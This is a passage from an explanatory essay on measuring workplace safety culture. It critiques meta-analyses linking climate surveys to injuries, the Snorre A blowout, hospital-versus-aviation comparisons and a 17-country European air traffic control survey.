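Suppose five welders rate the statement "My supervisor stops unsafe work", and answer 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3. The mean is 4. The squared distances from the mean add up to 2, and dividing by one less than the number of welders gives s² = 0.5, so r = 0.75. A common cut-off is 0.70, and *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) gives this value as an example of acceptable agreement. The crew's r is above the cut-off, so 4 is a fair summary of its members' views.

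A crew that answers 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1 also has a mean of 4, but its variance is 3 and r is −0.5, which means its members agree less than if they had answered at random. Perhaps the last welder works nights under a different supervisor. Anyone who saw only the mean would think the two crews had the same climate and would miss the person in the second crew who most needs help.

The index also has a weakness, because it compares real answers with random ones and people rarely answer at random. If caution or politeness leads everyone to tick 4 or 5 whatever the statement, a crew of ten that splits evenly between those answers gets r = 0.86 even if its members share no view of safety. Such habits also differ between countries.

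### The pooled studies

A single study of a few factories can easily mislead, so researchers combine many studies in a meta-analysis, which averages their correlations and gives more weight to larger samples. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and here a negative one means better safety climates go with fewer injuries. The figures below are also adjusted upward for unreliable measurement, because a noisy questionnaire makes any real link look weaker.

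In an early pooled study from 2006, Sharon Clarke found that climate scores correlated at −0.33 with injuries after the survey and −0.22 with injuries before it, according to Beus and colleagues. Clarke mixed studies of individuals with studies of groups, which turned out to matter. Christian and colleagues separated the two in a pool of 90 studies on workplace safety. Beus and colleagues then did the same and also separated injuries before the survey from those after it.

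| Pooled study | Outcome | Samples | Correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | A person's accidents and injuries, past or later | 27 (27,639 people) | −0.14 | 2% |
| Christian and colleagues | A group's accidents and injuries, past or later | 13 (421 groups) | −0.39 | 15% |
| Beus and colleagues | A person's past injuries | 32 (16,011 people) | −0.16 | 3% |
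| Beus and colleagues | A group's past injuries | 10 (251 groups) | −0.29 | 8% |
| Beus and colleagues | A group's later injuries | 11 (448 groups) | −0.24 | 6% |

The last column is the square of the correlation. For later injuries, −0.24 × −0.24 is 0.058, so differences in climate account for about 6% of the variation in injuries between groups. The rest comes from factors such as the type of work, the equipment, the staffing and luck. If workplaces were split into a better and a worse half by climate score, roughly 58% of the better half would go on to have fewer injuries than the typical workplace, compared with 50% by chance. That could help a company with 500 sites decide which ones to visit first, but the score is a poor basis for judging any one site.

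The correlations are stronger for groups than for individuals, probably partly for statistical reasons. Whether a particular roofer gets hurt this year is mostly luck, and the roofer's answers may depend on last week's argument with the boss. Averaging over 50 roofers removes much of this random variation. Beus and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out such a statistical explanation, though they think that shared perceptions also have a real effect.

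Climate scores are much better at predicting how safely people say they work. Christian and colleagues report correlations of about 0.5 with safe behaviour. But in 30 of the 31 samples of individuals, workers rated their own behaviour, so people who like to present a good picture may have inflated both scores. This problem does not seem to explain the link with injuries. For groups, the correlation was −0.42 when injury counts came from medical and official records and only −0.21 when they came from the workers themselves, although just two samples used workers' own counts.

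### Reverse causation

An injury can lower the score a worker gives on a safety questionnaire. A worker who lost a finger in March, for example, will probably give the company low marks for safety in June. A researcher who compares the June answers with the past year's injuries will find that low scores go with more injuries, and may mistake this for evidence that a bad climate causes injuries.

Most of the research is open to this objection. Only 12 of the 90 studies that Christian and colleagues pooled followed people over time. For individual workers, Beus and colleagues found 32 samples that compared climate with earlier injuries, but only one study, of 49 workers, that compared it with later injuries.

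The best-known result from Beus and colleagues is that past injuries predict a group's climate score better than the score predicts later injuries (−0.29 against −0.24). That ranking doesn't support strong conclusions, because the 95% confidence intervals, before the adjustment for unreliable measurement, almost coincide (−0.41 to −0.10 and −0.37 to −0.07). Clarke had found the opposite order. Beus and colleagues call the difference very small and conclude that injuries and climate influence each other.

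Another reason to doubt the ranking is that the slightly higher figure for past injuries may come from worse questionnaires. Some questionnaires contain contaminated items, which measure something other than climate, most commonly how dangerous the job is. Roofers will say that roofing is dangerous even under the best management, and they also fall more often than clerks, so an item about danger will correlate with injuries whatever the climate is like. Four experts went through the questionnaires and marked such items. In the studies of groups' past injuries, 28% of the content was contaminated on average, against 4% in the studies of later injuries. The more contaminated the questionnaire, the stronger its correlation with past injuries.

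Counting only injuries that happen after the survey does not settle the question of cause either. A dangerous old press may injure people before the survey, which lowers their scores, and then injure more people afterwards. The scores then predict the later injuries correctly but add nothing to what the site's accident book already showed. A convincing test would check whether climate scores improve a forecast already based on past injuries and the type of work.

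Staff perceptions of management's commitment to safety correlated at −0.30 with later injuries across 10 samples, and this was the only questionnaire theme consistently linked to injuries across settings. Higher scores for safety communication and safety procedures were followed by slightly more injuries, but each result comes from four small samples and could easily be chance. A very short questionnaire should probably focus on management's commitment.

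### Injuries that nobody reports

The injury counts are also flawed. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 American government audit which suggested that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, because employees fear being disciplined or losing a bonus.

Suppose that one warehouse has 10 injuries in a year and its staff report nine. Another has 20, but its staff report only six because a reported injury costs the team its bonus, so the second warehouse looks safer. If its workers describe its poor climate honestly on the questionnaire, the study will find that a bad climate goes with few injuries, and the true link between bad climate and injuries will be stronger than the published one. If they are too frightened to be honest on the questionnaire as well, fear will give the warehouse both a good climate score and a good injury record, and the study will seem to confirm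 that the questionnaire works. The pooled figures don't show how often each of these happens.

### Spills and fires at chemical plants

Payne and colleagues avoided several of these difficulties. They used the company's records of process safety incidents, which are harder to hide than minor injuries, and compared each site's score with its incidents in the year before the survey and the year after. All the sites belonged to one company, so they had the same top managers and the same definition of an incident. The analysis covers 7,728 respondents at the 62 sites where survey answers could be matched to incident records.

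The statement most closely linked to incidents was "We do a good job of routine housekeeping at this site." Sites that scored higher on it had fewer small fires and explosions both before the survey (−0.40) and after it (−0.44), and fewer of the more serious spills and releases. Prompt correction of safety problems was also consistently linked to fewer incidents (for small fires, −0.35 before the survey and −0.34 after it). Payne and colleagues suggest that a tidy site has fewer hazards, and that any worker can judge tidiness at a glance, but few can tell whether a pressure valve is in good order.

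This result is appealing but fragile. The study tests 12 statements against three kinds of incident at four levels of seriousness, which makes 144 correlations with the year after the survey. Five were statistically significant at the usual 5% level, while chance alone would produce about seven. All five are in the expected direction and involve the same two statements, which is some evidence that they are real. But sites with many small fires also tend to have many spills, so one coincidence can produce several of these correlations. The incident counts also do not appear to be adjusted for site size, and a big, busy plant might well have more fires and more clutter.

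Staff agreement with the two statements closest to the theory of safety culture did not predict accidents. One statement was that operators could shut down equipment when a safety device failed, and the other was that site managers focused on process safety in their audits. Payne and colleagues think that almost every site may have done well on such points, leaving too little variation for a link to appear. That explanation does not fit their own figures, because the sites differed more on these two statements than on housekeeping.

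The survey answers were also linked about as strongly to incidents before the survey as to incidents after it. This would be expected if the answers reflected a lasting feature of each site, such as old equipment, that already showed in the incident records.

### Snorre A

In 2003 researchers surveyed the safety culture on Snorre A, a floating oil and gas platform in the Norwegian North Sea. On 28 November 2004 the platform came close to one of the worst accidents in the history of Norwegian oil. This is one of the few cases where researchers measured an organisation's safety culture shortly before it nearly had a disaster. Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compares the survey with two investigations of the incident.

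The crew was pulling pipe out of a damaged well so that the operator, Statoil (now Equinor), could reuse part of it. The pipe acted like a syringe plunger and sucked gas up from the reservoir. According to Equinor (2005), the gas escaped through a worn section of the well's steel lining and came out of the seabed.

Lindberg's *Blowout on Snorre A* describes what followed. Early that evening the gas on the platform reached 60% of the concentration at which a spark could ignite it. Later the crew saw the sea boiling with gas and shut off the main power to avoid sparks. But they needed that power to pump heavy mud into the well and stop the flow. By then helicopters had evacuated all but 75 of the 216 people aboard. The platform's manager, Dag Lygre, decided to restart the generators and risk an explosion, since there was no point in staying unless they tried to stop the flow. The crew mixed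 mud through the night. The next morning they pumped in almost the last of it, and the pressure fell to zero.

The Petroleum Safety Authority, Norway's regulator, concluded that "only chance and favourable circumstances" had prevented a major accident. It found 28 breaches of the rules, including poor risk assessment and too little involvement by managers. Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005) summarises what a deeper study by Statoil and a university research unit concluded about the culture. Staff had not understood a reorganisation well enough, and it left them unclear about who was responsible for what. They also knew too little about risky operations, and colleagues and managers had not sufficiently welcomed professional objections and critical questions.

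In the 2003 survey, staff gave a largely favourable account of safety on the platform. Antonsen found that this account differed drastically from what investigators wrote after the blowout.

The survey probably asked the wrong people. Of the 28 breaches, 21 occurred on land, where engineers planned the work, and only seven on the platform. A crew can honestly report that its members look after each other without knowing about a bad risk assessment in an office on shore. The earliest breach happened more than a year before the blowout, at about the time of the survey, so a later decline in the culture is a less likely explanation.

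Staff may also have stopped noticing the pressure they worked under. The platform had changed operator twice in four years. Its chief safety delegate, Anders Lothe, said afterwards that all three operators had driven it like a supercharged car with too little maintenance. *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery* (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008) similarly blames a culture of optimising business performance that had spread to safety-critical work. People who have known only that pressure for years may well tick "agree" when asked whether safety comes first, as NASA's staff probably would have.

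The investigators could also be wrong, since they already knew the outcome. The regulator itself praised the commitment of those who stayed aboard, and Wackers and Coeckelbergh credit the crew's imagination with saving the platform. On that evidence, the favourable answers of 2003 had some basis in the crew's ability, but they gave little information about how the company planned its wells.

Later events make it harder to dismiss the criticism as hindsight. In 2005 Equinor reported that it had reviewed other parts of its organisation and found no similar weaknesses. It then had well control incidents at Gullfaks C in 2010 and, some years later, on the Songa Endurance rig. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Statoil Troll Songa Endurance investigation of well control incident* lists breaches on the rig that largely match those in the two earlier incidents. So the weaknesses were probably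 real, and the company had trouble finding them elsewhere even when it knew what to look for.

The platform's case shows that a workplace can score well on a survey while in serious danger, but one platform, chosen because it had a blowout, cannot prove that surveys fail in general. In a milder example from Norway's railways, Rolfsen (2017) found in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* that questionnaires and interviews gave different results in the same organisation, and argues that questionnaires alone are not enough.

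### From injuries to disasters

Nearly all the evidence that climate scores predict anything concerns injuries, which are a poor guide to process safety. A score that predicts back sprains might therefore be no help in predicting a disaster like the Texas City refinery explosion.

The evidence from chemical plants is more relevant to the question, because small fires and spills are at least the right kind of event. But the most serious incidents, such as those with property damage above $150,000, were too rare to analyse. Even at the next level of severity down, sites averaged about 0.1 fires and explosions in the year after the survey, or roughly six in the whole sample, and no statement on the questionnaire predicted them.

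A larger study would not help much. Suppose that a plant with a good climate has one major accident in 1,000 years of operation and a plant with a bad climate has two. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need data from about 24,000 years of operation for each kind of plant. The 62 chemical sites would have to operate for more than 700 years to provide that much data. Researchers also can't rely on a single survey of each plant over such a long period. In Beus and colleagues' studies, climate scores predicted injuries less well when researchers counted injuries over a longer period, and the average period was only nine months.

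## Comparing industries

People often tell hospitals to learn from aviation, which has a reputation for taking safety more seriously than medicine does. One way to check this is to ask people in both industries the same questions and compare their answers.

### Hospital staff and naval aviators

*Differences in Safety Climate between Hospital Personnel and Naval Aviators* (Gaba, Singer and colleagues, 2003) compared staff at 15 hospitals with American naval aviators from 226 squadrons. The two groups had filled in different surveys, but 23 of the questions were similar. An answer to one of these counted as "problematic" if it suggested the absence of a safety climate. Hospital staff gave problematic answers 17.5% of the time and aviators 5.6%. On some questions, the rate among hospital staff was up to 12 times the rate among aviators.

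*Stanford-VA Palo Alto Survey Examines Health Care Workers' Attitudes Toward Safety* (Singer, 2003) reports that about a third of hospital staff felt they got no reward for quickly identifying a serious mistake, and almost as many expected punishment if one of their own mistakes came to light. Almost a third thought that doctors and nurses could easily hide serious mistakes.

The gap widens when the comparison leaves out the many hospital employees who never do anything dangerous. Staff in emergency departments, operating theatres and similar units gave problematic answers 20.9% of the time. The gap might have been wider still with typical hospitals, since the researchers picked the hospitals in the study partly because they were already trying to improve patient safety.

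Only about half of the hospital staff responded, compared with 85% in the Navy. But even if the hospital staff who didn't respond had given no problematic answers, the hospital figure would have been almost 9%, still well above the aviators' 5.6%.

### How aviators fill in a form

There is more reason to doubt the aviators' answers. O'Connor, Buttrey and colleagues (2011), in *Identifying and Addressing the Limitations of Safety Climate Surveys*, examined 110,014 completed copies of the naval survey from 2000 to 2009. They had planned to test which themes the survey measured, but found signs that many aviators were not reading it carefully:

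- On more than half of the forms, the aviator had given the same rating to at least 40 of the 52 statements that the researchers checked.
- From 2006 the Navy recorded how long people took. About half finished in under ten minutes, which allows less than ten seconds for each of the survey's 61 statements, and these people varied their answers less than the others did.
- One statement appeared twice, word for word, and the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.69.

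The answer that people repeated was usually "agree", which counts as healthy for most of the statements. An aviator who ticks it all the way down the page to get back to work therefore improves the Navy's result. (Some of the sameness may be sincere, since people in a well-run squadron could honestly agree with nearly everything.)

Wording also has a large effect on answers. Five of the statements were negative, such as "Command leaders permit cutting corners to get a job done". Aviators gave unfavourable answers to these 16% of the time, against about 4.5% across the whole survey, and O'Connor and colleagues attributed the higher rate at least partly to confusion. This difference within the Navy is about as large as the one between aviators and hospital staff. Similar questions may therefore not be close enough in wording to compare industries.

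In October 2004 the Navy made the survey compulsory, and the answers became more uniform. The 2003 comparison avoided this problem because its naval data come from 1998 to 2001, but a larger repeat in 2007 did not. In the repeat, aviators again scored about three times better on average than staff at 67 American hospitals.

Aviators probably think more highly of their organisation's safety than hospital staff think of theirs, since the gap is wide and has appeared twice. The size of the gap and its implications for accidents are much less certain. *Measuring Safety Climate in Aviation*, a 2011 review of 23 studies, found that most had not tested whether their questionnaires could distinguish safer groups from less safe ones.

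### Pilots, rail drivers and bus drivers

Bjørnskau and Longva (2009), in *Sikkerhetskultur i transport*, avoided the matching problem by giving people in four branches of Norwegian transport the same 24 questions. The answers add up to a score between 24 and 120.

| Group | Respondents | Response rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter pilots | 71 | 37% | 91.0 |
| Airline pilots | 584 | 45% | 88.7 |
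| Rail drivers | 237 | 36% | 83.6 |
| Bus drivers | 514 | 75% | 80.2 |

Most people would have guessed this order, but the groups are fairly close together. The 11-point gap between helicopter pilots and bus drivers is less than half a point per question on a five-point scale. The questionnaire also somewhat favoured the pilots, because its questions came from an aviation safety network. The researchers had to drop a 25th question because its wording seemed foreign to rail and bus drivers.

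Job satisfaction may affect safety culture scores more than industry does. Bus drivers who fully agreed that they were happy at work gave their companies an average of 86, not far below the airline pilots' score. Those who fully disagreed gave scores roughly 20 points lower. Some of the gap between pilots and bus drivers could therefore come from a difference in general contentment, although drivers may also be unhappy because their company neglects safety.

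More recent comparisons are weaker. *Non-Technical Skills* (Ibiam, 2021), a doctoral thesis, surveyed 232 safety experts from the nuclear, aviation and oil and gas industries. It concluded that nuclear operators could do more to train front-line staff in skills such as teamwork and decision-making. More than half of the experts worked in the nuclear industry, and asking experts about their own organisations doesn't show how front-line staff see those organisations.

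### General and industry-specific questions

Questionnaire writers have to choose between comparability and useful detail. A nurse, a pilot and a welder can all answer a general statement such as "Safety is given a high priority by management". "Company management cares more about on-time delivery than my safety" comes from a questionnaire for truck drivers. If drivers agree with it, the company knows it should look at its delivery schedules, whereas from a bad score on the general statement it learns only that something is wrong. But the company can't compare its drivers' score on the delivery statement with a hospital's, because hospitals have no equivalent score.

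Jiang, Lavaysse and Probst (2018), in *Safety climate and safety outcomes*, asked whether general or industry-specific questionnaires better predict safety outcomes. They pooled 120 samples covering 81,213 people. Of these samples, 84 used general questionnaires and 36 used industry-specific ones. The table shows how strongly individuals' climate scores correlated with four outcomes, with the number of samples in brackets.

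| Outcome | Industry-specific | General |
|---|---|---|
| Safety behaviour | 0.53 (24) | 0.47 (62) |
| Perceived risk of the job | −0.51 (4) | −0.38 (16) |
| Accidents and injuries | −0.10 (11) | −0.17 (36) |
| Other adverse events, such as errors and near misses | −0.09 (9) | −0.32 (13) |

Scores on industry-specific questionnaires were more strongly linked to behaviour and perceived risk, while scores on general ones were more strongly linked to adverse events other than accidents and injuries. For accidents and injuries, the difference disappeared after controlling for how dangerous each industry was and whether the accidents happened before or after the survey. Scores were much more weakly linked to events after the survey than to events before it, which again points to some reverse causation.

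Jiang and colleagues had predicted most of this pattern. They argue that a questionnaire should work best when its questions are as specific or as general as the outcome it is meant to predict. Safe behaviour varies by industry. It may mean placing a drill bit face down in a dental surgery or wearing ear protection in a paper mill, whereas a broken bone is the same injury everywhere. This explanation works less well for errors and near misses, where general questionnaires had their biggest advantage. These can also be specific to an industry, as when a nurse gives the wrong dose. The figures also compare different studies of different workforces, so something other than the wording may have produced the gap. In addition, the researchers counted a questionnaire as industry-specific if it mentioned the industry at all, even if only in the words "in your health care setting".

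This helps a little in comparing industries, because a general questionnaire seems to predict accidents no worse than an industry-specific one. But the same questions can mean different things in different workplaces. Keiser and Payne (2018) gave a general questionnaire to 746 people in five kinds of university laboratory, from chemistry to research with human subjects and computers, and it failed the tests of measurement equivalence. If meanings differ between laboratories, they probably differ at least as much between a cockpit and a hospital ward.

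Even the word "safety" is ambiguous. A nurse may take it to mean protecting patients from harm or avoiding a back injury at work. Wright, Canham and Watson (2017), in *Assessing safety culture: recent developments and lessons learnt*, recommend saying at the start which kind of safety the questions are about. At the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, they used two matched questionnaires, one on workplace safety and the other on the safety of the company's products. This is a sensible compromise because the two sets of questions match except for their examples.

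Grades from different questionnaires should not be compared, because their rating scales can differ. On three scales used in industry, an organisation with 83% of the maximum score would get the top grade on one and "average" on the other two.

### What each industry asks of itself

Industries' guidelines differ on what a safety culture should contain. In *Safety Culture Development*, Karanikas, Soltani and colleagues (2016) drew up 36 markers of safety culture from the research literature, based on Reason's five components and some general conditions an organisation needs. They then checked how many of these appeared in the guidelines of seven industries: aviation, railways, oil and gas, nuclear power, health care, defence and shipping. Each industry's guidelines covered between 53% and 69% of the markers, and the differences between industries were significant.

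The guidelines can differ more in content than a gap of six markers suggests. Two guidelines with 19 markers each could in principle share as few as two. If each industry wrote a questionnaire from its own guidelines, the questionnaires would measure noticeably different things under the same name. The markers are also weak evidence of practice, because an industry may ignore thorough guidelines or do many good things that its guidelines leave out.

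### What differs apart from culture

Even if the gap between aviators and hospital staff is real, it could come from the conditions in which they work. Bjørnskau and Longva explain the order of their four groups mostly by such conditions. An air crash is a catastrophe, and strict international rules govern aviation. Railways have strict national rules and their own inspectorate, while bus companies work under much looser safety rules.

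Accidents in aviation are also hard to miss, and they kill the crew along with the passengers, so a pilot who ignores a warning risks their own life. A doctor's mistake usually harms one patient at a time and only occasionally the doctor, for example through a slip with a needle. Because the patient was often already seriously ill, even the people who caused the death may mistake it for the natural course of the disease.

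Feedback is also slower in medicine than in aviation. A pilot who comes in too fast finds out within seconds. A surgeon whose patient develops an infection may hear about it a week later, or not at all if the patient goes to another hospital. People can't learn from mistakes they never hear about, however much they care about safety.

Professional autonomy is harder to classify as structural or cultural. Airline pilots follow standard procedures closely enough that two who have never met can fly together safely, while senior doctors have traditionally had much more freedom to choose their own methods. This difference is arguably structural, because patients vary more than aircraft do, but it is also cultural, because it reflects what doctors believe about their profession.

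Competition can strengthen or weaken safety. A bus company that bids for work on price may be tempted to spend less on training or maintenance. Airlines also compete fiercely, but where the same rules bind all of them, none can undercut its rivals by skipping an inspection.

The age of an industry's safety system matters because such systems take decades to build. According to PSQH, an American magazine on patient safety, the Navy set up a centre in 1951 to collect and study information on aviation accidents. When Gaba's team made its comparison, naval aviation had been doing this work for about half a century, while many hospitals had only just begun to treat error as something to manage.

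If these conditions explain most of the gap, a hospital that copies aviation's checklists and slogans will gain little unless it also changes how it finds out about mistakes. There is some evidence that the conditions are not decisive, since one hospital in the 2007 comparison did as well as the naval average. That was the best result among many hospitals, so it probably owes something to luck, but hospital work evidently doesn't rule out a good score.

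### Why accident rates don't settle it

Death rates, like questionnaires, are hard to compare between industries, because someone has to judge which hospital deaths were avoidable. Suppose a hospital admits 20,000 patients a year and 400 of them die. One team of doctors reads the files and judges that better care would have saved 12, while a stricter team says 24. The rate of avoidable deaths is then either 600 or 1,200 per million stays, depending on who read the files. Airlines can count deaths in crashes without judging whether the passengers would have died anyway.

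The choice of unit matters even more. If one flight in a million has an accident that kills everyone aboard, a passenger's risk of death is one in a million per flight. On the lower estimate, a hospital stay is 600 times as dangerous as a flight. But a stay might last five days and a flight two hours, so per hour the hospital is only ten times as dangerous. Both ratios are correct, but neither is strong evidence about culture, because an airline can cancel a flight in a storm while an emergency department has to treat whoever arrives.

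Self-reported accidents are no better a measure. The Norwegian bus and rail drivers who reported one accident or serious incident in the past year rated their company's safety culture highest, above those who reported none. Bjørnskau and Longva think this is partly because drivers admit mistakes more readily when they trust the company. An industry where people report accidents openly can therefore look more dangerous than one where they keep quiet.

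Even the Navy's progress is hard to credit to culture. It had 2,266 major aircraft accidents in 1953, which killed 423 of its people, and in 2004 it had 30 in the most serious class. The two counts may use different definitions of an accident, and PSQH attributes the improvement partly to better aircraft.

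## Comparing countries

Comparing countries within one industry avoids some of the problems of comparing hospitals with the Navy. Air traffic controllers in Finland and Greece do nearly the same job, and both follow European standards as well as their own employer's rules. If they still answer questions about safety differently, the cause is more likely to be something about their countries. That could be the law or labour relations, but most researchers have looked at national culture, meaning the values and habits that people in a country tend to share.

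### Hofstede's dimensions

The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede analysed questionnaires that IBM staff in 50 countries had filled in between 1967 and 1973. He scored each country on five dimensions: power distance, uncertainty avoidance, collectivism, masculinity (valuing competition and success above relationships and quality of life) and short-term orientation. The first two come up most often in discussions of safety.

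OSHwiki defines power distance as how far the less powerful members of an organisation accept that power is unequal. Where it is high, a junior controller who sees a supervisor make a mistake may say nothing. Uncertainty avoidance is how strongly people prefer structured situations to unstructured ones. It differs from caution. Control room staff who dislike uncertainty may follow every procedure and still cope badly with an emergency that no procedure covers. They may also hide errors because they cannot be sure what will happen if they admit them.

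Critics object that Hofstede reduces whole societies to a few numbers and treats each nation as uniform. IBM employees were also hardly typical of their countries. Defenders reply that the scores describe only general tendencies, and using a single employer does avoid confusing differences between companies with differences between countries. The IBM data were about 40 years old when researchers first applied them to European air traffic controllers.

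There is also some doubt about how much these dimensions matter for safety. *Country-Specific Safety Culture Forum* (2024), a report on Japan by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, cites research in which management's perceived commitment to safety affected risky behaviour and safety performance more than national dimensions did. Neighbouring countries with similar cultures can also have very different injury rates. On one joint Danish and Swedish construction project, the Danish workers lost time to injuries at four times the Swedish rate. The researchers attributed part of the gap to differences in safety legislation, job stability, training and attitudes.

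### Air traffic control in 17 countries

*Safety sans Frontières* (Reader, Noort and colleagues, 2015) describes that construction project and then reports its own, much larger comparison. Between 2011 and 2013, 10,717 air traffic service employees in 17 European countries filled in a safety culture questionnaire. The analysis covers about 6,400 of them: 5,176 operational staff (such as controllers and their supervisors) and 1,230 managers. The average response rate was 61%, ranging from 22% to 98% across services.

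The questionnaire has 19 items on six themes: management's commitment to safety, collaboration, incident reporting, communication, colleagues' commitment, and support such as adequate staffing. A typical item is "Voicing concerns about safety is encouraged". The researchers shortened an earlier 36-item version by removing items that did not work reliably. That was reasonable, but it may have removed some of the subjects on which countries differ most.

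Before comparing scores, Reader and colleagues tested for measurement equivalence. They divided the staff into eight groups, operational staff and managers in each of four regions, and fitted one statistical model to all of them. In this model, a person's answer to an item depends on a baseline, on the person's underlying view of the theme, and on random noise:

answer = baseline + loading × underlying view + noise

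The loading is how much the answer rises when the view becomes more favourable. The researchers then required more and more parts of the model to be equal in every group, and measured how much worse it fitted the answers. Their main index of fit, the CFI, has a maximum of 1. They treated a CFI of 0.90 as acceptable, and a drop of more than 0.01 as a sign that the new requirement did not hold.

| What has to be equal in every group | In plain words | CFI |
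|---|---|---|
| Only the structure | The same items belong to the same themes | 0.918 |
| Item loadings | Each item follows its theme equally closely | 0.907 |
| Theme loadings | Each theme follows the broader factors equally closely | 0.899 |
| Item baselines | People with the same view give the same answer | 0.747 |
| Item baselines, managers only | The same, but leaving operational staff free to differ | 0.884 |
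| Theme baselines | Adds nothing in this model | 0.884 |
| Covariances | The broader factors are equally related to each other | 0.877 |
| Factor variances | Views are equally spread out | 0.874 |
| Residual errors | The broader factors explain the themes equally well | 0.864 |
| Measurement variances | Answers to each item contain equal noise | 0.783 |

Tested separately, the eight groups had CFIs between 0.884 and 0.936, with western operational staff the lowest. In the joint tests, a second index, the RMSEA, ranged from 0.024 to 0.038, and anything below 0.06 counts as good.

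The results in the two rows on loadings were fairly good, although the first drop was slightly over the limit. They suggest that the items measure the same themes across Europe. Comparing averages also requires equal baselines. Two bathroom scales can both register an extra kilo correctly even if one always reads two kilos too heavy. For example, staff rate the statement that people who report incidents "are treated in a just and fair manner". In a country where prosecutors charge controllers after an accident, staff might give this a lower rating because of the prosecutors, even if their employer treats them fairly.

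The test of equal baselines failed badly, with a drop of 0.152. Reader and colleagues attributed this to variation among operational staff and relaxed the requirement for that group. The failure is hard to interpret because the model seems to have held the groups' underlying averages equal as well as the baselines. Researchers normally let those averages differ so that they test only the baselines. With both held equal, the model would fail if the items were biased, but also if northern and southern controllers had different views.

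The paper nevertheless concludes that its model is equivalent across cultures, which is too strong. The evidence supports using the same six themes everywhere, but it doesn't show that a score of 3 from one country's controllers means the same as a 3 from another's. The test also pooled the countries in each region, so it could easily have missed an item that staff in a single country read differently.

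### The tendency to agree

A response style is a habit of answering questionnaires that distorts comparison, such as agreeing with most statements. Reader and colleagues expected this habit to be strongest in regions where people defer to superiors, and calculated a balance for each person:

balance = (items agreed with − items disagreed with) / number of items

If answers are counted as ticked, without reversing the unfavourable statements, a controller who agrees with 12 of the 19 items, disagrees with four and is neutral on three has a balance of (12 − 4)/19 = 0.42. A controller who ticks "agree" for every item scores 1. An honest controller at an excellent service, who agrees with all 17 favourable statements and disagrees with the two unfavourable ones, scores (17 − 2)/19 = 0.79. With so few unfavourable statements, the formula can hardly distinguish a habit of agreeing from satisfaction.

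Reader and colleagues found signs of the habit in every region but no support for their prediction. Judging by their figures, region also accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the balance. This regional variation may reflect differences in habits or the differences in safety culture that they wanted to measure. If it reflects safety culture, correcting for it would remove part of the result.

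### North and south

Northern Europe scored highest and southern Europe lowest on every theme except colleagues' commitment, with western and eastern Europe in between. The average scores for three of the themes, on a scale from 1 to 5, show where the gap comes from.

| Theme and group | North | West | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management's commitment: operational staff | 4.24 | 3.47 | 3.71 | 2.50 |
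| Management's commitment: managers | 4.44 | 3.90 | 4.03 | 4.03 |
| Incident reporting: operational staff | 4.08 | 3.23 | 3.00 | 2.26 |
| Incident reporting: managers | 4.17 | 3.42 | 3.37 | 3.55 |
| Colleagues' commitment: operational staff | 4.31 | 3.90 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Colleagues' commitment: managers | 4.24 | 3.77 | 3.87 | 3.88 |

This ranking may mean that northern services treat people who report errors better, or that northern staff are less willing to criticise their employer. Politeness towards superiors is a poor explanation, because it should raise scores where power distance is high, and those regions scored lower than the north. Southern controllers also do not seem to give low marks in general, since they rate their colleagues about as highly as western and eastern controllers do. They complain about management and about what happens to people who report errors.

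Southern managers, who mostly come from the same countries as the southern controllers, rate incident reporting slightly higher than western and eastern managers do. If national culture alone produced the scores, southern managers and controllers should differ from their counterparts elsewhere in roughly the same way. A conflict between southern controllers and their employers would fit the table better. The surveys also took place when several southern European governments were cutting public spending.

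The disagreement may even come mainly from one country. A single service employed 1,258 of the 1,916 operational staff surveyed in the south, or about two-thirds. The researchers weighted the answers to balance regions and occupations, but they don't describe doing the same for countries within a region.

Outsiders can't check this, because the paper doesn't name the countries. Reader and colleagues argue that a published low score would bring political pressure, and that a service might respond by hiding its problems or encouraging staff to answer favourably, and so reach a target without improving anything. The precaution seems sensible, but it prevents anyone from comparing the scores with strikes, court cases or accident records. The study collected no data on safety outcomes, and Reader and colleagues say that a low score does not necessarily mean unsafe air traffic control. Other researchers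 have compared airline safety records in 70 countries.

Studies in health care give more reason to doubt that a favourable score means good practice. *Patient Safety Culture in European Hospitals* combined a survey with interviews and observation in several EU countries, and found that staff perceptions sometimes differed from the practices that observers saw. A Croatian study, *The safety attitudes questionnaire for out-of-hours service in primary healthcare*, concluded that its questionnaire might not suit international comparison, because answers group into different themes where health care is organised differently. It suggests comparing single items instead, which avoids the grouping problem, but people can still answer the same item from different baselines.

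### Seventeen countries, not 6,400 people

Reader and colleagues also compared the safety scores with Hofstede's published figures for each country. They did not ask staff about national culture because such questions overlap with those on safety culture, for instance about speaking up to authority. Higher national scores on all five of Hofstede's dimensions went with lower safety culture scores. Incident reporting scores correlated at −0.40 with uncertainty avoidance and −0.28 with power distance.

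The paper calculates these correlations from about 6,400 people, so even tiny ones are statistically significant. But everyone in a country is assigned the same Hofstede score, so there are only 17 countries to compare. The correlation between national averages could well be stronger than −0.40, since averaging removes differences between individuals, but with 17 countries it would have to be stronger than about −0.48 to be statistically significant.

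Northern Europe also has the lowest average on all five dimensions. Other distinctive features of the region, such as its wealth or labour relations, would therefore also correlate with the safety scores, and 17 countries are too few to separate these explanations.

Even a solid link between national averages would reveal little about individuals. Suppose that in each of two countries, the controllers who most dislike uncertainty are also the most careful to report their errors. One country has more of these controllers, but fewer people report there because prosecutors charge anyone who admits a mistake. The country with more dislike of uncertainty then has less reporting, even though the people who dislike uncertainty report more within each country. A manager who avoided hiring people from the country with less reporting would turn away careful reporters.

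Occupation and employer can also change attitudes within one nationality. *Assessing professional cultural differences between airline pilots and air traffic controllers* compared 21 pilots with 13 controllers from the same national background and found that their work had affected how they related to superiors. *Assessment of workplace safety climate among power sector employees* (Arooj, Majid and colleagues, 2022) compared three power plants in Pakistan run by multinational companies with two run by local ones. The multinationals scored higher on six of seven themes, but only three of the differences were statistically significant, including the one for how far managers empower staff on safety (3.15 against 3.00 on a four-point scale). These differences are small, and the researchers found respondents through personal contacts, so the study is only weak evidence that a foreign employer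 can change a local safety climate.

### Adjusting for national culture

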